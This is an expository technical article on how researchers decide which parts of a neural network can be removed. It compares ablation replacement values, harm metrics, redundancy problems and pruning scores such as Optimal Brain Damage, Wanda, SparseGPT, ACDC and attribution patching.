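# Deciding which parts of a neural network can be removed: learned and hand-set criteria

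## What it means to remove part of a network, and what counts as harm

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are called activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed after training. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, alternate layers of neurons (MLP layers) with attention layers. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones.

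Trained networks usually contain more parts than any given job requires. Deleting a large share of the weights, or silencing some of the heads, often leaves the output nearly the same. Engineers want to know which parts they can remove because a pruned network uses less memory, time and electricity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned, want to know which parts produce a particular behaviour. If the behaviour persists with almost everything else switched off, the small set of parts still running, called a circuit, is a candidate explanation of it.

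Pruning a network and explaining it use the same tools but different standards for which components to keep. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, suggests that someone who edits or prunes a model may need only the components that directly affect the output, while someone who wants to predict how the model will generalise should also keep some components that matter only through their influence on others.

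A component is any part of a network that can be switched off separately, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, or a connection between two heads. It can also be a subcomponent, which is a rank-one piece of a weight matrix formed by the outer product of two vectors, u and v. Its output is u scaled by the dot product of v and the incoming activations. Many subcomponents add up to the full matrix. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) train them so that as few as possible are necessary on any one input.

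Ablation means switching a component off, wholly or partly, and observing the change in output. A mask is the number from 0 to 1 that controls how far off the component is. If the component normally has the value A(x) on input x, and a is the value that stands in for it, the masked network uses

m · A(x) + (1 − m) · a

so that m = 1 leaves the component alone and m = 0 replaces it entirely. For a weight, a is simply zero and the mask just multiplies it. For an activation somebody has to choose a, and that is only one of the choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six:

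- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to cut components, single connections or whole paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- at which word positions to apply it;
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a spoiled one;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven well-known studies and found no two that had made the same six choices.

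### What to put in the gap

Removing an attention head means replacing its output with some value, because later layers still need an input there. Zero is the simplest choice. But if a neuron's activation lies between 5 and 6 on every input, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value far outside the usual range rather than removing the signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral activation, but still uses zeros for its main experiments and then repeats them with mean activations.

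Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over some set of inputs, about 5.5 for the neuron above. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input, often a near-copy of the original with the crucial words changed. A less common option adds random noise. Means and resampled values keep the network closer to its usual range, but as Miller and colleagues point out, they do not delete everything the component carries, only what varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt in the set calls for a person's name, the information that a name comes next can survive the ablation.

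Replacing activations with their means can also produce a combination that never occurs in normal operation. Mueller cites Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so that their mean is at the centre. A stricter test would count a component as irrelevant only if it could take any value from its normal range without harming the network's performance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes this test and reports that, in early trials, it was much harder for circuits to pass than mean ablation. The study still used mean ablation, treating it as an acceptable compromise.

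Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, approach the problem from the other end. They ask how well the network could have done without the component, and argue that a replacement value can do damage in two ways. It can delete information about the input that later layers needed. Or it can "spoof" those layers, by inserting information that belongs to some other input or that contradicts the rest of the network. Only deletion measures what the component was worth. Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to use the constant that does least damage:

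a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; A set to a), M(x))

where M is the network, L measures the distance between two outputs, and the average runs over the inputs of interest.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less expected harm than a*, the best constant. Suppose a method draws its replacement value at random, independently of x. Its expected harm is the average, over the draws, of the expected harm each value would do as a fixed constant. Every constant does at least as much expected harm as a*, so the average cannot be lower than the expected harm from a*. The bound also covers zero and the mean, since both are constants.

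Li and Janson tested this on a standard task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". They used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much harm as zeros, 33.0% as much as means and 17.7% as much as resampling. If their reading is right, about nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from inserting the zeros.

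Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds the optimal constant a* only approximately. The best constant for one component also depends on which others are off, so refitting it for each candidate is impractical in a search over thousands of circuits. An optimal constant, like a mean, can still contain information that is the same on every input. Optimizing identifies the least misleading constant for a given dataset and distance, but doesn't determine which dataset or distance to use.

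Ablating parameters avoids most of this. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, subtract rank-one pieces from a small language model's weight matrices. The altered matrices then act on whatever activations arrive, so nobody has to decide what a typical activation would have been. Given an incoming vector h, a piece contributes u(v·h), and subtracting the piece removes exactly that. This still amounts to setting the single number v·h to zero, but zero more plausibly means "off" for these pieces than for an arbitrary neuron, because the training process requires that shrinking an unneeded piece by any amount leaves the output unchanged.

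Pruning is meant to save computation and memory, so whatever replaces the removed part must use little of either. Nobody needs to store or multiply by a zero weight, and an engineer can fold a constant activation into the next layer's biases. A resampled activation requires running the network on a second input, which adds computation instead of saving it.

### How to measure the harm

A language model gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Researchers commonly use four measures of harm.

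- Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's top answer is the correct one.
- Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, such as "Mary" minus "John". Studies often report how much of the intact network's difference remains, as a percentage.
- Cross-entropy is −log p(correct token), averaged over tokens. It falls as the model puts more probability on the right answer.
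- KL divergence from the intact network is the sum, over all tokens t, of p(t) · log[p(t)/q(t)], where p is the intact network's distribution and q the ablated network's. It is zero only when the two coincide.

Measures of harm can disagree. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and the first is correct. The intact network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after an ablation the probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A measure that uses only the correct token's probability shows no change, while one that compares the full distributions does.

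| Measure (natural logarithms) | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer correct? | yes | yes |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Logit difference, first token minus second | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence from the intact network | 0 | 0.22 |

Removing the component did not change accuracy or cross-entropy. It increased the logit difference to 258% of its original value, which counts as an improvement on that metric. Only the KL divergence penalizes the change in the network's behavior.

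Which measure to prefer depends on the purpose of the removal. Accuracy and cross-entropy compare the output with the truth, whereas KL divergence compares it with the intact network's output, mistakes included. An ablation that corrects an error is welcome when pruning a model, but it is a defect when the aim is to explain the original network. Researchers seeking explanations still disagree about which measure to use. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both KL divergence and accuracy, noting that some researchers favour KL divergence because it covers the whole vocabulary, while others favour accuracy because KL divergence gives weight to tokens irrelevant to the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports separate figures for KL divergence, accuracy among the top one, five and ten answers, how badly the task fails without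 the circuit, and the circuit's size.

Any distance between the outputs of the ablated and the intact network can serve as a reconstruction loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Some studies instead rescale their measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the result with every component ablated from both the circuit's result and the whole model's result, then divides the first difference by the second. A circuit that matches the whole model therefore gets 1.

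The circuit literature usually uses "faithfulness" to mean how closely the output of the retained components matches the original network's output. Strictly, faithfulness is the degree to which those components reflect how the original network computes its output. A close match is evidence of faithfulness, and often the only evidence available, but it isn't proof, because the components could produce the same output in a different way.

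### One input or a whole dataset

A component may be unnecessary on one input and essential on the next. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026 has 67 million parameters, and about 10,000 of its rank-one pieces remained in use after training. An average of 205 of these pieces (2.1%) mattered at any one position in a text, according to a trained function that predicts each piece's importance for each input. Hardly any of the pieces can therefore be removed permanently, even though nearly all of them can be removed at any single position.

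Pruning a weight removes it on every input, so deciding whether to prune it requires estimating the harm over all the inputs the model will receive. Deciding whether a component belongs to the circuit for a task requires estimating the harm only over that task's inputs. Both estimates are usually averages, which can hide large harm on a few inputs. If removing a component raises the loss by 2 on 1% of inputs and has no effect on the rest, the average harm is 0.02, the same as for a component whose removal raises the loss by 0.02 on every input.

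The percentage recovered also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the intact network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the ablated network has 3.6 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 4.6/4.1, or 112% recovered. Dividing first gives 90% and 1,000%, which average to 545%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares the two orders and attributes the extreme values on prompts where the intact figure is close to zero to the ratio itself, not to a major fault in the circuit.

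That explains the outliers Miller and colleagues saw on the IOI task, some of which reached tens of thousands of per cent. It explains less well their other finding, an interquartile range of up to 50%. The circuit they tested matched the model on average but did not match it on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the mean.

### How far the verdict moves

Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by hand, and it is now the most studied circuit in any language model. They replaced the activations outside the circuit with means, at specified word positions, and recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, to a median well above 100% at the original word positions. Ablating at all positions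 lowered the score, and so did resampling instead of using means when they ablated whole components. Some combinations scored below 0%, which would mean that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The number of prompts used to compute the mean also affected the score. Researchers who started with a different test might have found a different circuit.

A toy network that Miller and colleagues examined makes it hard to argue that only one test for removal is correct. Its weights were compiled from a short program, so its workings are known exactly. It computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection seems dispensable, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys the information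 and shows the connection to be essential. Both results are right, because zeroing tests how the network does the whole job and resampling tests how it handles the part that varies between inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement value in the search as in the definition of the "true" circuit, three quite different search methods all recovered that circuit perfectly.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They took published circuits and made variants of the same size by swapping components. They scored each variant by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then checked how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on 100 fresh prompts. On Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year, the worse circuit of a pair got the better score in 4.4% of pairs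 when removed components were given resampled values. When they were set to zero, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance, and the wrongly preferred circuits were on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

The comparison slightly favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling for the check on fresh prompts. But zeros are not always the worst option. When the published IOI circuit was compared with its own variants, the score misranked 33.9% of pairs when removed signals were replaced with means, but only 3.9% when they were replaced with zeros. Geng and colleagues argue that the replaced signals change the conditions in which the retained components operate, so a circuit can score well by tolerating the replacements. When they restored some of the intact network's signals in 100 persistent cases of misranking, the ranking became correct in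 96. They had selected those cases, so the result shows that the mechanism is real but not how much of the problem it accounts for.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits reproduce both a model's correct answers and its errors. Optimal ablation, which replaces components outside the circuit with learned constants, improved agreement with the model for some circuits on a task of completing Python documentation, but large gaps remained on indirect object identification (IOI).

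### Why a component has no importance of its own

A component may still have no definite importance even after we make all these choices, such as replacing it with zeros, using a single input, and measuring the change in output with a simple distance. Two small examples show this.

In the first example, the output is y = max(A, B), and components A and B both equal 1. In the second, y = x + 3x − 3x, where one component supplies 3x and another supplies −3x.

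| Switched off | Redundant pair: y = max(A, B) | Cancelling pair: y = x + 3x − 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | x |
| The first only | 1 | −2x |
| The second only | 1 | 4x |
| Both | 0 | x |

Ablating either A or B alone doesn't change the output. Anyone who tests components one at a time will therefore conclude that both can be removed, but removing both loses the whole output. One of them has to stay, though it can be either. For the cancelling pair, the one-at-a-time test gives the opposite error. Removing either component alone shifts the output by 3x, in opposite directions, so both look necessary, but removing them together leaves the output unchanged.

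Philosophers of causation have long known the problem of redundant causes. Mueller illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without either rock, so on the simplest counterfactual test neither broke it. Testing in the other direction helps, because if both components start switched off, switching on either one raises y from 0 to 1, and both look important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes this asymmetry and also the reverse case, where the output requires both components. There, switching off either one changes the output, but restoring only one does not. Chen and colleagues build on the same logic to show that the smallest circuit with the best output match contains exactly one connection from each redundant group, and that it can be any connection in the group. Two runs of the same search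 can therefore return different circuits and both be correct.

As of 2024, nobody had yet shown groups of simultaneously active, fully redundant components in a large language model. Mueller expected that several causes of one effect would more often just add up, which leaves each of them detectable. However, a similar effect was already well documented in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over once the main heads are removed, a form of self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well one-at-a-time ablation identifies these backups, using the probability that a true backup ranks above some other head, where 0.5 is guessing. One-at-a-time ablation scored 0.60 with zeros as the replacement value and 0.75 with means. A ranking that takes joint ablations into account scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whatever the replacement value.

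Something like the cancelling pair occurs in the same model. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the published circuit. Ablating the other 118 as well undid part of the damage. They also prove that the effect of ablating any set equals the sum of the effects of ablating each member alone, plus interaction terms for every pair and larger group within the set. For the redundant pair, this gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, so the whole effect comes from the interaction.

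The cancelling pair has no interaction, because its signed effects, 3x and −3x, sum to the joint effect of zero. Measuring harm as a distance discards the signs and hides this cancellation, so a score that kept them would solve the problem. For the redundant pair, no way of combining the single effects would give the joint effect.

### Score, pressure and cut-off

Every criterion for removal assigns a number to the harm of removing a component, although that harm depends on context. Each criterion has three parts, even where its inventors do not separate them. The importance score estimates how much harm removing each component would do, the sparsity pressure sets how much removal is wanted, and the cut-off determines which scores lead to removal. In the simplest pruning rule, the score of a weight is its absolute size, the pressure is an instruction such as "remove 80%", and the cut-off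 is the size that 80% of the weights fall below. A person sets this rule in advance, and the data affect the outcome only through the trained weights.

A component's score can be learned. Gradient descent can adjust one mask per component for a whole task, or it can train a function that predicts, for each input, how far every component resists ablation, a quantity that Bushnaq and colleagues call causal importance. Training can also make the choice of cut-off matter less by pushing most values towards 0 or 1. In the 2026 decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues tried keeping every component with a predicted importance above 0, above 0.1 and above 0.5. Cross-entropy was 2.94, 2.95 and 3.02, against 2.71 for the original model, so any cut-off between 0 and 0.1 gives almost the same result. Few criteria are so insensitive to the cut-off. Mueller criticises circuit studies for imposing an arbitrary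 threshold on continuous effects, so that a component just below it is not counted as a cause.

A predictor trained only to preserve the network's output can do so perfectly by rating every component fully important and removing nothing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey therefore add a sparsity penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the predicted importances. They choose its weight and exponent by hand.

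Suppose the penalty for keeping a component is λ and the penalty for removing it is its harm h. Minimising the total penalty then keeps the component exactly when h exceeds λ. A component with harm 0.05 is therefore unimportant when λ = 0.1 but important when λ = 0.01, although the network and the measured harm are the same. For the redundant pair, the total penalty is 2λ for keeping both, λ for keeping one and 1 for keeping neither. For any λ between 0 and 1, the best solution is therefore to keep just one, but either will do, so which one the optimiser keeps is arbitrary.

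Learned and hand-set criteria therefore differ in degree. The predecessor of stochastic parameter decomposition required users to specify in advance how many components each input should use. The newer method replaces that fixed number with a penalty for using components, weighted by λ. This improves on the earlier method by letting a hard input use more components than an easy one, but someone still has to choose λ. An algorithm could tune λ until the pruned network reaches a target size or loss, but someone would then have to choose the target. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future work could predict the point on the trade-off between accuracy and brevity at which each component should drop out, so that users could decide afterwards how much detail to keep.

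A criterion can make two kinds of error. False removal is labelling a component unimportant when the network needs it, and false retention is labelling a component important when it could be removed. Scoring components one at a time leads to false removal on the redundant pair, where at least one of the two "unimportant" labels must be false. It leads to false retention on the cancelling pair, at least if the goal is pruning. If the goal is explanation, it is less clear that labelling both components important is an error. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues would keep both, because they require the output to be preserved under every combination of ablations among the unimportant parts, including the worst one an optimiser can find, and removing just one of this pair changes the output.

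The two errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. A pruner who keeps too much uses more memory and computing time than necessary, and one who removes too much will see accuracy fall, provided the test data include inputs that need the missing part. A researcher who leaves one half of a redundant pair out of a circuit won't notice the error, because the output still matches perfectly. Mueller considers this worse than a random loss of detail because, if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablating one component at a time will consistently miss the same kinds.

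## Scoring components with a fixed formula

The most direct way to score components is to switch each one off in turn and measure how much worse the network performs. This requires at least one run of the network per component, and a large language model has billions of weights. Fixed formulas instead estimate the harm from quantities that take less computation to obtain: the weights, the activations on a sample of inputs, and the derivatives that training already uses.

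### Weight size and curvature

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by their absolute value |w|, either within each layer or across the whole network, and removes the smallest. It needs no data and no extra runs, but it is a good guide to what can be removed only if changing any weight by the same amount does about the same harm.

Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, replaced that assumption with an estimate of the harm itself. Let E be the training error, and let each weight i change by a small amount δᵢ. A Taylor series then gives

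change in E = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (over i ≠ j) + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. The hᵢⱼ terms describe interactions between weights. The h values form a matrix called the Hessian.

Le Cun and colleagues drop everything except the curvature term. The slopes vanish if training has reached a minimum of the error. Ignoring the interactions means treating the harm from deleting several weights as the sum of their separate harms. Ignoring the higher-order terms means treating the error as nearly quadratic. Deleting a weight changes it by −w, so its score is

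½ · h · w²

Under Optimal Brain Damage, a weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 scores ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5, and a weight of 1.0 with curvature 0.2 scores ½ · 0.2 · 1.0² = 0.1. Optimal Brain Damage would therefore remove the larger weight, while magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one.

Le Cun and colleagues studied a digit-recognition network with about 2,600 parameters, whose full Hessian has about 6.5 million entries. Computing only the diagonal entries, which are the curvatures for each parameter, takes about as much computation as a gradient and uses a similar backward pass, but that pass is harder to implement in modern software. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) used a random approximation instead and needed 1,000 small batches of data, with ten repetitions on each, to get close to the true curvatures.

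The summed scores predicted the actual rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that the prediction fell short, because the neglected interactions mattered more with each deletion and the quadratic approximation was less accurate for larger weights. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 1,500 parameters, 60% of the total, with almost no loss of performance.

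Deleting a weight changes it by its full magnitude, so any formula based on a Taylor series is least reliable for the largest weights. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, describes two remedies, pruning gradually and recomputing the Hessian along the way. The assumption that the slope is zero can also fail. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) keeps the slope term in the criterion, which makes it clear that the term disappears only if training has converged.

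### Correcting the weights that remain

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions in every network they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole Hessian H and adjusts the surviving weights to make up for each deletion. To delete weight q, it looks for the set of changes δ that minimises ½ δᵀHδ while forcing weight q to zero. The solution is

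δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · (column q of H⁻¹)

and the error that remains after this correction is the score:

w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

Suppose two weights both equal 1, both have curvature 2, and their interaction is 1.8. This can happen when two inputs to a neuron rise and fall nearly together. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a score of 0.19, because it raises the surviving weight from 1 to 1.9, which replaces most of the deleted weight's contribution.

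In the same example, adding up the weights' separate scores gives the wrong estimate for deleting both. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that the error will rise by 2, but without any correction it rises by 3.8. If the weights were 1 and −1, their effects would mostly cancel and the error would rise by only 0.2, but the prediction would still be 2.

Hassibi and Stork tested the three scores on a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the problem, and further training couldn't repair the other two. When they trained the original network from other starting points, the other two methods, which take less computation, sometimes picked the right weight, while Optimal Brain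 Surgeon always did. On three larger benchmark problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with the same accuracy.

The drawback is that the Hessian of a network with n weights has n² entries, and the time needed to compute its inverse grows with n² times the number of training examples. For a network with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries.

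Both scores extend to groups of weights. *S³* (2026) scores a block either by adding up the Optimal Brain Damage scores of its weights or by using the corresponding part of the inverse Hessian. The second method accounts for interactions within the block and allows for changes in the remaining weights that compensate for removing the block.

### Using the slope alone

Other scores use only the slope term, which Le Cun and colleagues discarded. If a neuron has activation A, and the loss has slope g with respect to A, setting the neuron to zero changes the loss by about −A · g. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for every neuron, so this activation-times-gradient score takes little more compute than a training step.

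Slopes can still be useful after training because, at a minimum of the loss, only their average over the training data is zero for each weight. If the slope is 3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half, the average is zero although the weight affects the loss on every input. First-order scores therefore usually take absolute values or squares before averaging across inputs.

### Pruning language models

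Magnitude pruning was a strong baseline for smaller networks but works badly on large language models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) tested it on OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters. The model stayed accurate only until 10% of its weights were removed, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, blame the inputs that the weights act on. In models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few positions in the activations carry values about 100 times larger than the rest, and a small weight on such an input can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Their score, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input:

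score of weight from input j to output i = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over a small sample of text. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages.

Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. For a single neuron whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, harm can be defined as half the squared change in output, summed over the sample. Zeroing weight j changes the output by −wⱼxⱼ at each token, so the harm is ½ wⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖² and the curvature is ‖Xⱼ‖². The weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 has an input of size 10, so Wanda scores it at 1. The weight of 1.0 with curvature 0.2 has an input of size 0.45 and scores 0.45. Both methods therefore remove the larger weight. However, Optimal Brain Damage measures harm to the training error of the whole network, while Wanda measures harm to one neuron's output. Wanda therefore scores a change in that output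 the same whether later layers would amplify it or be unaffected by it.

Wanda also compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and removes the same share from each of these groups. On language models, this worked better than ranking all the weights in a layer together, even when the score was plain magnitude. Sun and colleagues did not see the same advantage on image classifiers, so the choice of which weights to compare is part of the criterion and may not carry over from one kind of network to another.

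SparseGPT adapts Optimal Brain Surgeon. For each layer, it looks for a mask M and new weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where W holds the original weights, X the layer's inputs, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The error here is exactly quadratic, so Optimal Brain Surgeon's correction is exact for each deletion. The trouble is that every row of the matrix has its own pattern of deleted weights and would need its own inverse Hessian. The total time would grow with the fourth power of the layer's width.

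Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by working through the columns in a fixed order. When they delete a weight, they adjust only the weights in later columns of the same row. All rows can then share one sequence of inverse matrices, so the time grows with the cube of the width instead. They choose which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns, so that later choices reflect earlier corrections. Adjusting fewer weights makes each correction weaker, but it let them remove 50–60% of the 175-billion-parameter model's weights in under four and a half hours, with little loss of accuracy.

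For a single layer, the three scores differ mainly in how much they take into account about the inputs:

| Score | Formula | Information about the inputs | Time for a layer of width d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | \|w\| | none | no calculation beyond reading the weights |
| Wanda | \|w\| · ‖X‖ | size of each input | grows with d² |
| SparseGPT | w² / [H⁻¹]_jj | sizes and correlations of inputs | grows with d³ |

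Sun and colleagues compared magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT by using each to remove half the weights from Meta's LLaMA models, without retraining, and averaging accuracy over seven tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude, 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 67.1% before pruning, 60.9% with magnitude, 67.0% with Wanda and 67.3% with SparseGPT. Accounting for correlations between inputs, as SparseGPT does, therefore added very little accuracy once the score included the sizes of the inputs, as Wanda's does. Computing Wanda's scores could also be 300 times faster than computing SparseGPT's.

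Work from 2025 and 2026 still builds on these formulas. *Thanos* (2025) derives its score for language models from Optimal Brain Surgeon. *Wanda++* (2025) extends Wanda's score with gradients calculated over a region of the network, and treats magnitude as the usual baseline. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT and simpler. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) calls SparseGPT impractical at scale, which is hard to reconcile with Frantar and Alistarh's timings on a single GPU.

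### Testing connections one at a time

Circuit researchers usually work with attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them, which number in the thousands rather than the billions, so they can run many of the ablations. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the procedure that researchers had been following by hand. Its algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), needs a set of prompts that produce the behaviour, a matching set of altered prompts that do not, and a threshold τ.

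1. Start with every connection in place, at the network's output.
2. Take one incoming connection and replace its signal with the one from the altered prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the intact network.
4. If the increase is below τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the remaining connections, working backwards to the input.

ACDC's removals are permanent, so each score depends on which components it has already removed. This helps with redundancy. In the pair y = max(A, B), ACDC removes whichever component it tests first, because y doesn't change, and keeps the other, because removing that one too would change y by 1. Conmy and colleagues mention one case in which the testing order changed their results. The procedure doesn't help with a cancelling pair, because removing either component first does harm and ACDC never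 tries removing both together.

The threshold also limits the increase in KL divergence from each removal, not the total increase. If every removal adds slightly less than 0.001, 30,000 removals could in principle add almost 30.

On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. People still have to choose the prompts, the level of detail, the measure of harm and the threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a more recent overview, is therefore generous in saying that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for this task and for indirect object identification without human intervention. Conmy and colleagues themselves also report that the method is not robust and depends heavily on the altered prompts. On two small networks with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced signals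 with those from altered prompts. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered the circuit perfectly on at least one of the networks, at any threshold above zero.

### Estimating the tests with gradients

Running up to 32,000 tests is feasible for GPT-2 small but expensive for anything much larger or for a finer division of the network. Attribution patching, a method that Neel Nanda described in 2022, replaces the tests with a first-order estimate. If a component has activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, the estimated change in the measure of harm L is

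(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

with the slope taken at the original activation. For a component with many activations, the method adds up these products. A run on each prompt and one backward pass supply everything needed to score all the components. With a′ = 0, this is the activation-times-gradient score again.

A straight-line estimate fails when the function bends between the current value a and the replacement value a′. Let f(a) = min(1, a), which rises with a up to 1 and then stays flat. At a = 5 the slope is 0, so the estimated effect of setting a to 0 is (0 − 5) · 0 = 0, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0. A component that the network needs gets the lowest possible score and would be wrongly removed. Researchers call this saturation. Adding a second-derivative term to the estimate doesn't help, because the second derivative at a = 5 is also 0.

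A slope-based estimate can also overstate a component's importance. If f(a) = a(1 − a) and a = 1, the slope is −1, so the estimated change in f from setting a to 0 is 1. But f is 0 at both points, so removing the component does no harm.

The softmax function in attention heads is a common source of saturation. A head assigns a score to each earlier word, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1. If two words have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995% of the attention. The slope there is so small that, based on the gradient, lowering the 10 to 0 would reduce that share by only about 0.05 percentage points. The actual reduction is 50 points, over a thousand times more. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, cite earlier work showing that gradient estimates are reasonably accurate in many cases but unreliable when softmax is saturated.

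One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between a and a′ and multiplies the average by a′ − a. On the path from 5 to 0, the slope of min(1, a) is 0 for the first four fifths and 1 for the last fifth. The average is 0.2, and 0.2 · (−5) = −1, the correct change. Each point requires another forward and backward pass, and using too few points can miss the bend. Dividing the path into five equal parts and taking the slope at the middle of each gives exactly −1, but with two parts the slopes at 3.75 and 1.25 are both 0, so the estimate is 0 again.

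With several components, the result also depends on whether they are moved towards 0 separately or together. For example, let f = min(1, A + B), with A and B both equal to 1. Removing either alone has no effect, and the ordinary gradient score for each is 0. If both move towards 0 together, the slope of f with respect to each component is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so the estimated effect of removing each component is −0.5. The two estimates add up to −1, the effect of removing both. They show that A and B matter jointly, but not that either alone would be enough to keep f at 1.

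### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

All the methods so far score predefined components. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, also uses a fixed score to help find the components. Gradient descent adjusts the components, but the scoring formula and selection rule stay the same.

APD lists all the network's weights as one long vector, θ*. It then creates C components, P₁ to P_C, each a vector of the same length as θ*. A component can therefore include weights from any number of neurons and layers. The first training loss is the squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components, which pushes them to add up to the original network.

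The next step scores every component on each input x. Testing every combination of ablations would be impossible, since even 130 components have 2¹³⁰ combinations. APD uses a gradient estimate instead. For each output o of the network f, it multiplies the slope of that output with respect to every weight by the corresponding entry of P_c and adds up the products. The sum is a first-order estimate of how much output o would change if P_c were gone. The score is the root mean square of these estimates over all d outputs:

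A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( ∂fₒ/∂θ · P_c )² ]

This takes one forward run and one backward pass for each output.

APD then keeps the k components with the highest scores, adds them together, and runs the network with that sum as its weights. A second loss penalises any difference between this reduced network's output and the original's. Training makes the selected components better at reproducing the output on similar inputs, which should raise their scores on those inputs. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also require some internal activations to match, because the reduced network could otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

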